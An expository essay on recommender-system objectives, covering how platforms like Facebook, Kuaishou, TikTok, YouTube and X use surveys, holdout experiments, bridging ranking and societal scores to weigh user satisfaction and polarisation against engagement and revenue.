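Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports one model's accuracy in more detail. Facebook asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests from 1 to 5, then converts the ratings to yes or no. When Facebook's older rules of thumb identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. The model based on the survey is right 63.2% of the time, a large improvement, but more than a third of the matches it identifies are still wrong.

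### Who answers

Few users answer surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, so a million views produce at most about 100 answers, alongside a million records of how long people watched.

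If engineers train one model on both viewing records and survey answers, the viewing records far outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the survey answers to update a small, separate set of parameters. A further training step then shifts the main model slightly towards ranking videos that users found satisfying above those they did not.

People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 relaxed users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 1,000 hurried users, of whom 40% are satisfied. Overall, 60% are satisfied. If 10% of the relaxed users and 2% of the hurried ones reply, the platform receives 88 positive answers out of 120 and estimates satisfaction at 73%.

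TikTok corrects for this by using a second model to predict how likely each user is to answer, then weighting each answer in inverse proportion to that probability. In the example, a relaxed user's answer counts 10 times and a hurried user's counts 50 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. A drawback is that the estimate now depends heavily on 20 hurried people. The method also corrects only for differences that the model captures. If hurried users reply mainly when a video annoys them, the estimate will still be wrong.

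The timing of the question creates another gap. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer reflects some experience of it. People who swipe away at once are therefore never asked, and the model has to predict their answers.

### What an answer measures

Small changes in the wording of a survey can affect the answers. Participants in the workshop said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and considered "worth your time" too low a standard to separate good items from excellent ones. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

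An answer can also depend on the user's mood or self-image. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing, and Li and colleagues say they want to capture the immediate experience. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't measure what the user thinks on reflection. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self may be the one tapping "satisfied". Some platforms instead ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. This gives the impulse time to pass, but it misses anyone too unhappy to come back.

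Self-image is harder to deal with. Users may hide what they enjoy, and may rate a lecture highly out of respect for the subject. Researchers sometimes ask indirectly, for instance whether a post would make people angry instead of whether it angered the respondent. This makes it easier to answer honestly, but the platform then learns what users believe about others rather than how they reacted themselves.

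YouTube's measure, "valued watchtime", counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate at four or five stars. Because it combines ratings with viewing time, lectures that people praise but don't watch add little to it. If a feed ranked videos by this measure, a video with an expected 20 minutes of viewing and a 0.3 chance of a high rating would score 6. One with 8 minutes and a 0.8 chance would score 6.4 and rank higher. The measure still rewards length, since an hour-long video with a 0.3 chance of a high rating would score 18 if people watched to the end.

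Even sincere, well-considered answers are not always enough to decide what a platform should recommend. YouTube notes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it does not want to recommend such videos even if viewers rate them highly.

### Surveys compared with other signals

| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Main biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey about an item | Interrupts users and requires a prediction model | Random views, but few answers | Who answers, wording, mood, self-image |
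| Settings and topic controls | Cheap to run, but users have to find them | A few percent of users at most | Over-represents people who explore settings |
| "Show less" requests | One tap | Potentially every item, but people rarely use them | Unclear reasons, tactical use |
| Quality ratings | Paid raters, then software that imitates them | Potentially every item | The standards of the raters and the company |
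| Later regret | Follow-up surveys | Usually a whole session or app | Memory, and the absence of people who left |

Moehring and colleagues, the Knight-Georgetown working group, consider explicit controls the most robust guide to users' long-term preferences when people use them, but people often don't. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. Low use of a control is therefore weak evidence that people don't want what it offers. One platform at the workshop increased participation as much as tenfold through better prompts and placement. People may also give up on controls because, as Moehring and colleagues note, using them often seems to change little or nothing in the feed.

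A "show less" request is easier to make, since the button can sit next to the post. Meta (2022) found that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see fewer like it, possibly because they have seen enough. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking, the "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, people also report and block accounts to damage rivals, so some platforms limit how much reports and blocks count.

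Quality ratings avoid the problem of scarce answers, because one rating of an item can serve every viewer. But because the rating is the same for everyone, it can't show what an individual values. A chess tutorial may be excellent and still useless to someone who doesn't play.

Regret is probably the signal closest to what people think on reflection, but engineers can't use regret about a whole platform to decide which posts to move down. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, with far lower figures for YouTube and Netflix. Broad measures also respond very little to changes in ranking. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of a feed designed to promote "meaningful social interactions" with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being.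 According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The practical choice is to rank posts using answers about individual items and use the broader questions as a check.

### Results from working systems

Several companies have published results from adding such predictions to their ranking.

| Platform | What it predicted | Reported change |
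| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook Reels | Match with the user's interests | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, two settings | Satisfaction with the video | "Satisfied" +0.5% and +0.9%, "dissatisfied" −1.1% and −0.7%, watch time about +0.5% in both |
| TikTok | Dislike, or a view that the video is inappropriate | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57%, "inappropriate" answers −2.06% |
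| Facebook, political posts | "Worth your time" | Views of misinformation −12% |

These results show that a platform can raise survey scores without losing engagement, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that users are better off. Facebook Reels and Kuaishou measured the improvement with the same kind of survey question they had used to train their models, so a flaw in the question would affect both the training and the test. TikTok's fall in reports is more persuasive, because users file reports without being asked.

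Companies are also more likely to launch and publicise a change when satisfaction and engagement rise together, so the published cases provide little evidence of how much engagement a company would give up for satisfaction. At least one company has accepted a loss in views. In 2012, YouTube added watch time to a system based on clicks, and kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time is also a measure of engagement, and YouTube later turned to surveys because people could regret the time they had spent.

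It is less clear whether surveys improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since reported that its Reels model improved retention, without giving a figure. Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

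### How predictions drift back to engagement

A survey model can reproduce the signals it was meant to correct. Facebook's Reels model, for example, uses the main ranking system's predictions as inputs. This is sensible when survey answers are scarce, because likes and watch time contain information about satisfaction. But suppose that posts which attract replies are usually conversations between friends, and that users call most of those worthwhile. A model that relies heavily on predicted replies may then score the provocative post at 0.6 and the guide at 0.65. The guide would need a weight above 15.4 to rank first, ten times the original figure.

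Facebook's engineers also added new information about users and videos, which should reduce the problem. A useful check would be to test the model only on items where engagement and survey answers disagree. Li and colleagues instead found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual, and took this as support for the survey. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, but a survey that always agreed with engagement would add nothing to the ranking.

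The choice of survey questions can also cause drift. Yu and colleagues note that the share of users who say they like TikTok's videos is strongly correlated with the number of daily users. A team judged on daily users has a reason to keep questions that correlate with that number and drop the others. After a few rounds of selection, the survey may do little more than predict visits, and at high expense.

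### Why short tests mislead

Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. Suppose a new feed makes each active user spend 3% more time on the app, but raises the share of users who leave each month from 1% to 1.5%. After two weeks, total use is still about 2.7% higher with the new feed, and the extra departures are hard to distinguish from chance. Total use is the same under both feeds after about six months, and about 3% lower under the new feed after a year.

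Facebook saw a reversal of this kind when it removed several quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. A team that stopped either test early would have been wrong about the long-term effect even on engagement.

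Notifications show the same pattern. Mazzucato and Strauss (2024) describe a 2020 finding by a team at Meta that sending fewer intrusive notifications improved both app use and user satisfaction over a year, although the short-term effects were very different. They give no figures for the gains. A plausible explanation is that each extra notification brings some people back that day but makes them more likely to ignore or switch off later ones.

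Instagram later found a way to send fewer notifications without waiting for such a delayed benefit. A system that targets the people most likely to tap a notification will choose many who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) instead estimated how much difference each notification would make, which let Instagram send substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a more varied mix again reduced the volume and raised engagement rates. A higher rate alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because it can rise when Instagram just drops the least popular notifications. If 100 notifications get 10 taps and Instagram drops the worst 50, which got 2, the rate rises from 10% to 16% while total taps fall from 10 to 8.

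Short tests can understate losses too. In one Facebook experiment, a mostly chronological feed had reduced time on the platform by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In a separate experiment in 2020, the average reduction over three months was 20%.

### Holdout experiments of a year or more

A holdout experiment keeps a random group of users on the old design while everyone else receives the changes. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to start a new one every year and run each for at least 12 months. During that time, the holdout group would receive only changes that prevent immediate harm, such as encouragement of self-harm, without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would compare the two groups on how many people still use it daily after one, six and twelve months, what users say about their experience, and indicators of harm or benefit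 such as well-being.

The holdout group has to be large enough to detect the effects that matter. For example, assume that about 80% of users normally remain after a year. Comparing a holdout group of about 12,600 people with a much larger group on the new design then gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, at the usual significance level. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take a holdout group of about 1.26 million. The smaller holdout group would contain only about 126 of the heaviest 1% of users, who may be the most at risk, so Moehring and colleagues recommend including extra people from such groups.

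Satisfaction and retention have to be reported together. If 60 of 100 users are happy and 20 of the unhappy ones leave, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 60% to 75%, even though no one has become happier.

An independent auditor would need to inspect both versions. A company that wanted to make its new design look good could neglect the old one, for example by not retraining the old design's prediction models on recent data. The holdout group would then see increasingly stale recommendations, which would make the year's changes look like an improvement. The working group also wants companies to publish the results, so that people can see when a year of changes has left users less satisfied.

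Such experiments are feasible. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But a general holdout tests a whole year of changes together, so a good change can hide a bad one. It also misses effects that spread between users. People in the holdout group see posts by creators who have adapted to the new ranking, and have friends who use the new feed. If the new design makes its users angrier, the holdout group may become angrier too, and the difference between the groups may stay small.

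### When retention measures habit

People can return to an app every day for a year because they value it or because opening it has become automatic. A design that builds a stronger habit would do well on retention in a 12-month holdout.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day for the average person. The Daily Herald reports that participants became slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives, and that they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended. Facebook had not changed in a way that would obviously explain the drop in use. The break may have weakened a habit, or people may have discovered that they missed Facebook less than they expected. Either way, measuring how much they valued Facebook by their earlier daily visits would overstate it.

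A platform could build a similar break into a holdout experiment. It would invite random users from both groups to take a month off, then compare how many came back and how much they used the app. If the new design had higher retention before the break but not after it, habit would be a likely explanation.

Another option is to measure value in money. Facebook has kept a random group of users free of advertisements for years. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes how researchers compared the value that users with and without advertisements placed on the service, in a sample of 53,083 people, using real offers of money to deactivate it. Such an offer makes people think about what the app is worth to them, which counting their visits does not. But it measures only what each person would lose by leaving while others stay, so it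 would miss the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

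## Scoring content for its effects on society

A feed can give every user what they value on reflection and still harm society, because a post can also affect people who never read it. Suppose a post satisfies 1,000 readers but leaves them slightly more contemptuous of their neighbours. The platform's survey collects 1,000 good ratings but misses the effect on the neighbours, because it covers only the readers. Hostility between groups is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the exchange between the platform and the reader.

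Readers may also fail to notice how a feed affects them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment by Burton and colleagues in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read three short posts, and stated their beliefs again. Posts that a reader's own political side had approved left beliefs more polarised and less accurate than any other selection did. But readers rated these posts as more insightful, so a survey term in the objective function would have rewarded a feed that selected them.

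A platform that wants to take account of such effects therefore needs another term in its value model:

V = engagement terms + survey terms − (weight × predicted harm to others)

Someone has to choose the weight, which is a value judgment. The harm is also hard to predict, because taps and clicks don't record it. Researchers have tried scoring posts with social science measures and looking for content that opposing groups both approve of.

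### From a tested measure to a ranking score

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) builds on the work of social scientists, who have already made many vague concepts precise enough to measure. If a definition is clear enough for two researchers to apply it the same way, a language model can probably apply it too. Jia, Lam and colleagues call a ranking objective based on such a definition a societal objective function.

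Their measure is one of anti-democratic attitudes, which other researchers had recently used in a study of 32,059 people. It has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
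- biased judgement of politicised facts

The original measure applies to people, so Jia and colleagues wrote a codebook of rules for rating how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Each of the eight attitudes gets a rating from 1 to 3, so the total runs from 8 to 24. For dislike of the other party, for example, raters look for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one, and a 3 if it has both.

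Before using a language model, the researchers tested the idea with human ratings. Two of them rated 405 political Facebook posts. The team then randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to read 60 of the posts in one of six feeds, or to read nothing. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The table compares each group with people who read a feed ranked by engagement. The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations.

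| Feed | Change in animosity (points) | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 | 0.25 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 | 0.20 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind warnings | −3.2 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Chronological | −4.8 | 0.23 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| No feed | −8.1 | 0.40 |

Moving or replacing the posts reduced animosity, and people spent about as long on the re-ranked feed as on the engagement feed. But the chronological feed did just as well, and reading nothing had the largest effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ranking by engagement than for this score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the chronological result but argue that platforms may prefer their method because it lets them keep control of the order of posts.

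In the second study, GPT-4 applied the codebook to 200 posts that the researchers had not used when writing its instructions. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.75. The third study tested both rankings on 558 new people. Average animosity was 74.8 points with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the human ratings and 69.3 with GPT-4's, which gives effect sizes of 0.27 and 0.25. In both experiments the effect came mainly from people with weak party loyalties, and among strong partisans it was too small to distinguish from chance.

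These feeds contained only political posts, while by one estimate that Jia and colleagues cite, only about 2% of Facebook posts are political. The re-ranked feed also sorted posts by the societal score alone, whereas a platform would more likely use it as one term among several. In the earlier example, the provocative post scored 1.05 on engagement and the practical guide 0.28. Suppose the codebook gives the provocative post 14 and the guide 8. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores become 0.375 and 0. The guide then ranks first if the weight on the societal term is above about 2.05. Unlike a survey prediction, this term is the same for every viewer, including those who would enjoy the post, because it represents harm to other people.

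### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking scores content using users' ratings instead of a codebook. One working example is Community Notes, which lets X's users add context to misleading posts. Anyone in the programme can write a note, and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X published whatever notes the majority liked, the larger or more active political side could publish its own notes and block the rest.

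To prevent this, X fits a model to all the ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out its formula:

Predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater tendency is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The system infers viewpoints from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics, by giving similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes. X publishes a note under the post if the note's quality term reaches 0.40.

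Suppose half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half have −1, the overall mean is 0.5, and nobody is especially generous or strict. The table shows how the model would fit the ratings of three notes that each have many ratings.

| Note | Ratings from the +1 side | Ratings from the −1 side | Note quality | Note viewpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All 1 | All 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
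| B | All 1 | All 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | All 1 | None | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The viewpoint term fully explains note B's ratings, so the quality term is 0. The model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for the +1 side and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the −1 side. Another thousand helpful ratings from the +1 side would not raise the quality term.

Note C is less clear, because any quality and viewpoint values that add up to 0.5 would fit the ratings. Penalties on large values determine which combination the model uses. The penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), so the combination with the smallest total penalty attributes only a sixth of the support to quality. Only note A reaches 0.40.

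*Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that extra support can even reduce a note's quality term. Suppose the only rating so far comes from someone with a mild viewpoint of 0.2, who calls the note somewhat helpful. That rating matches the overall mean, so the note's quality is 0. Then someone with a viewpoint of 1 calls it helpful. Because ratings now rise with viewpoint, the model treats the note as partisan, and with the same penalties its quality falls to about −0.08.

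This caution keeps many notes off the site. *Needs More Ratings* counts about 530,000 notes that pass every other test in the main model but fall short of 0.40. Some are presumably one-sided, but others may be good notes that too few people have rated. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the original algorithm under the programme's earlier name, reports that half of all notes had four ratings or fewer when the system was new.

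The formula does seem to separate quality from politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the quality term distinguished published notes from rejected ones, while a note's position on the main political axis did not help. The analysis also placed each rater and note on a second axis. X's main model uses only one, so a note could win support from both parties and still divide people along another axis.

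Two sides can also agree on something false. Burton and colleagues also tested a bridging feed, which increased consensus between liberals and conservatives in some cases. The feed that made people's factual judgements more accurate was a different one, which chose posts by how much they were expected to improve accuracy.

A platform that wants to rank a whole feed this way has to predict how each side would react to each post. Suppose one post would please 90% of one side and 10% of the other, and a second would please 45% of each. The first post ranks higher by average approval (50% to 45%), but the second ranks higher by approval on the less favourable side (45% to 10%).

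### Experiments on people's own feeds

Tests on real feeds have produced smaller and more mixed results than laboratory tests, in which people read posts that researchers have chosen. Most of the tests on real feeds measure affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters, often compared with feelings about one's own.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They gave some users a chronological feed. For other groups, they reduced reshared posts, ranked posts from like-minded sources lower, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and reports that none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. This was true even of the chronological feed, which considerably changed the political content people saw and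 reduced their use of the platforms.

One explanation is that these changes did not target hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted them in a ten-day experiment on X during the summer of 2024, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They did not need X's permission, because their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that re-ordered the feed before it was displayed. A language model checked political posts for the same eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues used, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

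After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. Another group saw about 11 extra flagged posts a day. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and the second group felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

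The estimate for the first group is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effect on engagement is also uncertain. In an early version of the paper, people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw and liked 4.15%, compared with 0.74% and 4.96% in the comparison group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a fall of more than a third in resharing would matter to a company, and the experiment was too small to rule it out. The Decoder reports that, in the published study, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

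In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed affective polarisation.

Switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed their political opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not shift opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted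 conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off.

This suggests another reason for the null results of 2020: switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. It also reveals a gap in any objective that scores only hostility, which would miss a feed that shifted its users' politics with polite posts.

Ranking affects social outcomes other than polarisation. The Bluesky experiment that Northwestern describes covered 2,000 Democrats and Republicans during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and made people worse at judging social norms. A platform could reduce one harm and leave others unchanged, so a term for a single harm is a narrow proxy for the public interest.

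### Five algorithms over six months

The largest and longest of these experiments is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. The analysis covers 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking.

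| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
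| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories on the user's topics from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. Part of the narrowing in the Challenge came from people becoming cooler towards their own party.

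The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to show that any one was better than another. Still, Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the idea behind Community Notes, had no significant effect of its own. Promoting constructive posts and demoting hostile ones together had a significant effect, while promotion alone did not.

The other outcomes were mixed:

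- Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.
- Reports of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations.
- Trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points out of 100.
- There was no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how many others support it.

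The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", but Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The drop was about 22 seconds a day per user on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, which is small for one person but would be noticeable to a company with billions of users. Time spent on X rose, which suggests that X's ranking had not been maximising it, so X might be able to reduce hostility without losing usage. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed, and they measured time rather than revenue.

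The fall in positive experiences came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Reading the news can be depressing, and both algorithms may have displaced posts that people cared about. The interests of users and society can conflict here, since a platform that judged Add News by its users' ratings would have dropped one of the two algorithms that reduced polarisation. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly reduce positive experiences.

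The main result could be a fluke. The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, and the effect on polarisation was significant at the usual 5% level. If the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. The five algorithms produced similar results, which also agreed with the earlier experiment on X, so chance is a less likely explanation.

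### What a small effect is worth

A change of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues use a more flattering comparison. American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction reverses about two and a half years of the rise. This is accurate, but the two and a half years reflect the slowness of the rise as much as the size of the effect.

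A better argument for valuing small effects is that a platform can apply an algorithm to everyone and keep it running. One-off measures, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But someone has to arrange each conversation, and the effects tend to fade. The Challenge also changed feeds only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, so its estimates may be too low.

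It is less clear whether the benefit would grow over time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding, but the paper itself suggests that users had probably finished adjusting by the end of the six months, so the direct effect would have levelled off. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says the effects seen in the ten-day experiment on X might either fade or build up.

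It is harder to show that warmer feelings lead to anything else. None of the feeds that Jia and colleagues tested changed support for undemocratic practices, and the Challenge did not change support for partisan violence. Stray and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation contributes to either. If it contributes to neither, a platform that reduces polarisation to protect democracy is optimising a poor proxy. Less contempt and more trust may still be worth having for their own sake. On present evidence, that would justify including such a term if it makes the feed only slightly worse for users, as appears to be the case with demoting toxic posts, but not if it makes the feed much worse.

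### Biased raters and justified anger

A model that scores hostility will sometimes make mistakes, and these may affect one political side more than the other. Suppose supporters of two parties each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hostile. The model catches 80 of the hostile posts on each side. It also wrongly flags 2% of the peaceful posts from one party (18 posts) and 6% from the other (54 posts). Its overall accuracy is 94%, but the second party's supporters have three times as many peaceful posts demoted.

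The published studies do not settle whether this happens. Piccardi and colleagues found similar effects on readers from both parties, but the model may still have treated writers from the two parties differently. The two researchers who rated posts for Jia and colleagues agreed closely, which shows that they applied the rules consistently, but they could still share a biased idea of what counts as exaggeration. Jia and colleagues also warn that a language model might misread the way a particular community writes. A platform could check for bias by asking people with different politics to judge the same sample of demoted posts, and it could publish the error rate for each side.

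Posts that express anger at an injustice are also likely to be scored wrongly. The codebook's rule for "support for undemocratic practices" gives a 2 to any post that contains name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if the post doesn't support an undemocratic practice. A nurse's furious post about a politician who closed her ward would lose points under this rule. As written, none of the three ratings fits a calm proposal to ignore an election result.

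This may explain GPT-4's worst result. The human raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1 on this part of the measure, but GPT-4's ratings matched theirs on only 72.5% of posts. GPT-4 must have given a higher rating to at least a quarter of all the posts where the humans saw no problem. It may have applied the written rule more literally than the people who wrote it. The error had little effect on the overall ranking, but it would matter a great deal to anyone whose protest it pushed down the feed.

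Piccardi and colleagues required several signs of hostility, which gives angry posts some protection. The toxicity scores in the Challenge give less protection because they count moral outrage, among other things, against a post. Jia and colleagues recommend balancing several values so that no single score determines what people see.

Bridging can also put dissenters at a disadvantage. In the Community Notes example, a note that both sides rate as unhelpful has a quality of −0.5, however accurate it is. A feed that used the same method would give a low rank to a small group's posts about a complaint that neither main party wants to hear. The group might reach more people under an engagement ranking, where a few thousand committed supporters can spread a post widely.

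Demoting a post is milder than deleting it. Discussing the experiment on X with Northeastern University, Jia cited concerns about censorship and said, "We didn't remove anything." In the laboratory study, participants saw the feed with content warnings as a much greater threat to free speech than the re-ranked feed. But demotion, unlike a warning, is nearly invisible. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. The lack of complaints about re-ranking is therefore weak evidence that people would accept it if they knew about it.

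### How creators would respond

All the browser experiments changed what some people read without changing everyone else's reasons for posting. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect of ranking. People who post learn which messages a ranking system rewards, and this gradually changes the supply of content for everybody.

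Suppose a politician can write an angry version of a post that reaches 20,000 people or a measured version that reaches 12,000. A browser extension that re-ranks the feed for one reader in a thousand barely changes those numbers, so the politician keeps writing the angry version. If the platform changed its ranking for everyone, the angry version might reach only 8,000. A politician who cared only about reach would then write the measured version, and even people who had never seen a re-ranked feed would come across less hostility elsewhere.

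Stray and colleagues expect this response to increase the benefits, and they cite evidence that less polarised users like and share less polarising content. That seems plausible, but creators could also learn to express the same contempt in words the model fails to detect. An experiment on individual readers cannot show which response would be stronger. A platform could find out by changing the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts, and comparing what people write and how they feel.

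A version of these algorithms is now available outside an experiment. In September 2026, Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, introduced MySky, a feed for Bluesky that lets users see how it ranks posts and change the ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes it as the result of years of work on the Challenge and other projects. Anyone with a Bluesky account can try it, but the people who choose to may already dislike hostile posts. Creators will also have little reason to write differently until such feeds reach a large part of their audience.

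## Combining goals, limits and safeguards in one objective

A platform that can predict what users value on reflection, and what harms other people, still has to combine these predictions with revenue. It can do so in three ways:

- A weighted sum maximises revenue minus a weight times harm.
- A harm limit maximises revenue as long as harm stays below a set level.
- A revenue floor minimises harm, or maximises some other public value, as long as revenue stays above a set level. The break-even ride platform, which maximised total surplus while covering its costs, was a design of this kind.

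Engineers call either kind of limit a guardrail. Even if the three designs produce the same result on the day a company adopts them, their results can be very different a year later.

### One trade-off under three designs

Suppose a platform chooses how strictly to screen its advertisers, some of whom are fraudsters. Looser screening lets in more doubtful ads and raises revenue, but each extra pound of revenue costs users more than the last. If users lose £H million a year to fraud, the doubtful ads earn the platform £20√H million. For example, if users lose £25 million, the ads earn £100 million.

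At that point, allowing another £1 million of harm would bring in about £2 million more revenue. This is the shadow price of the harm limit, the amount the maximised quantity would gain if the limit were one unit looser. Every limit implies a weight in this way, even if nobody chose one. Here the weight is 2, so a platform that gives harm that weight would also stop at £25 million of harm, as would one that minimises harm with a revenue floor of £100 million.

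The designs produce different results when conditions change. The same ads might do twice as much harm because AI tools make scams more convincing, or half as much because banks stop more of the payments. The table shows revenue from doubtful ads and harm to users, in millions of pounds.

| Design | At first | Same ads do twice the harm | Same ads do half the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, weight of 2 | Revenue 100, harm 25 | Revenue 50, harm 12.5 | Revenue 200, harm 50 |
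| Harm limit of 25 | Revenue 100, harm 25 | Revenue 71, harm 25 | Revenue 141, harm 25 |
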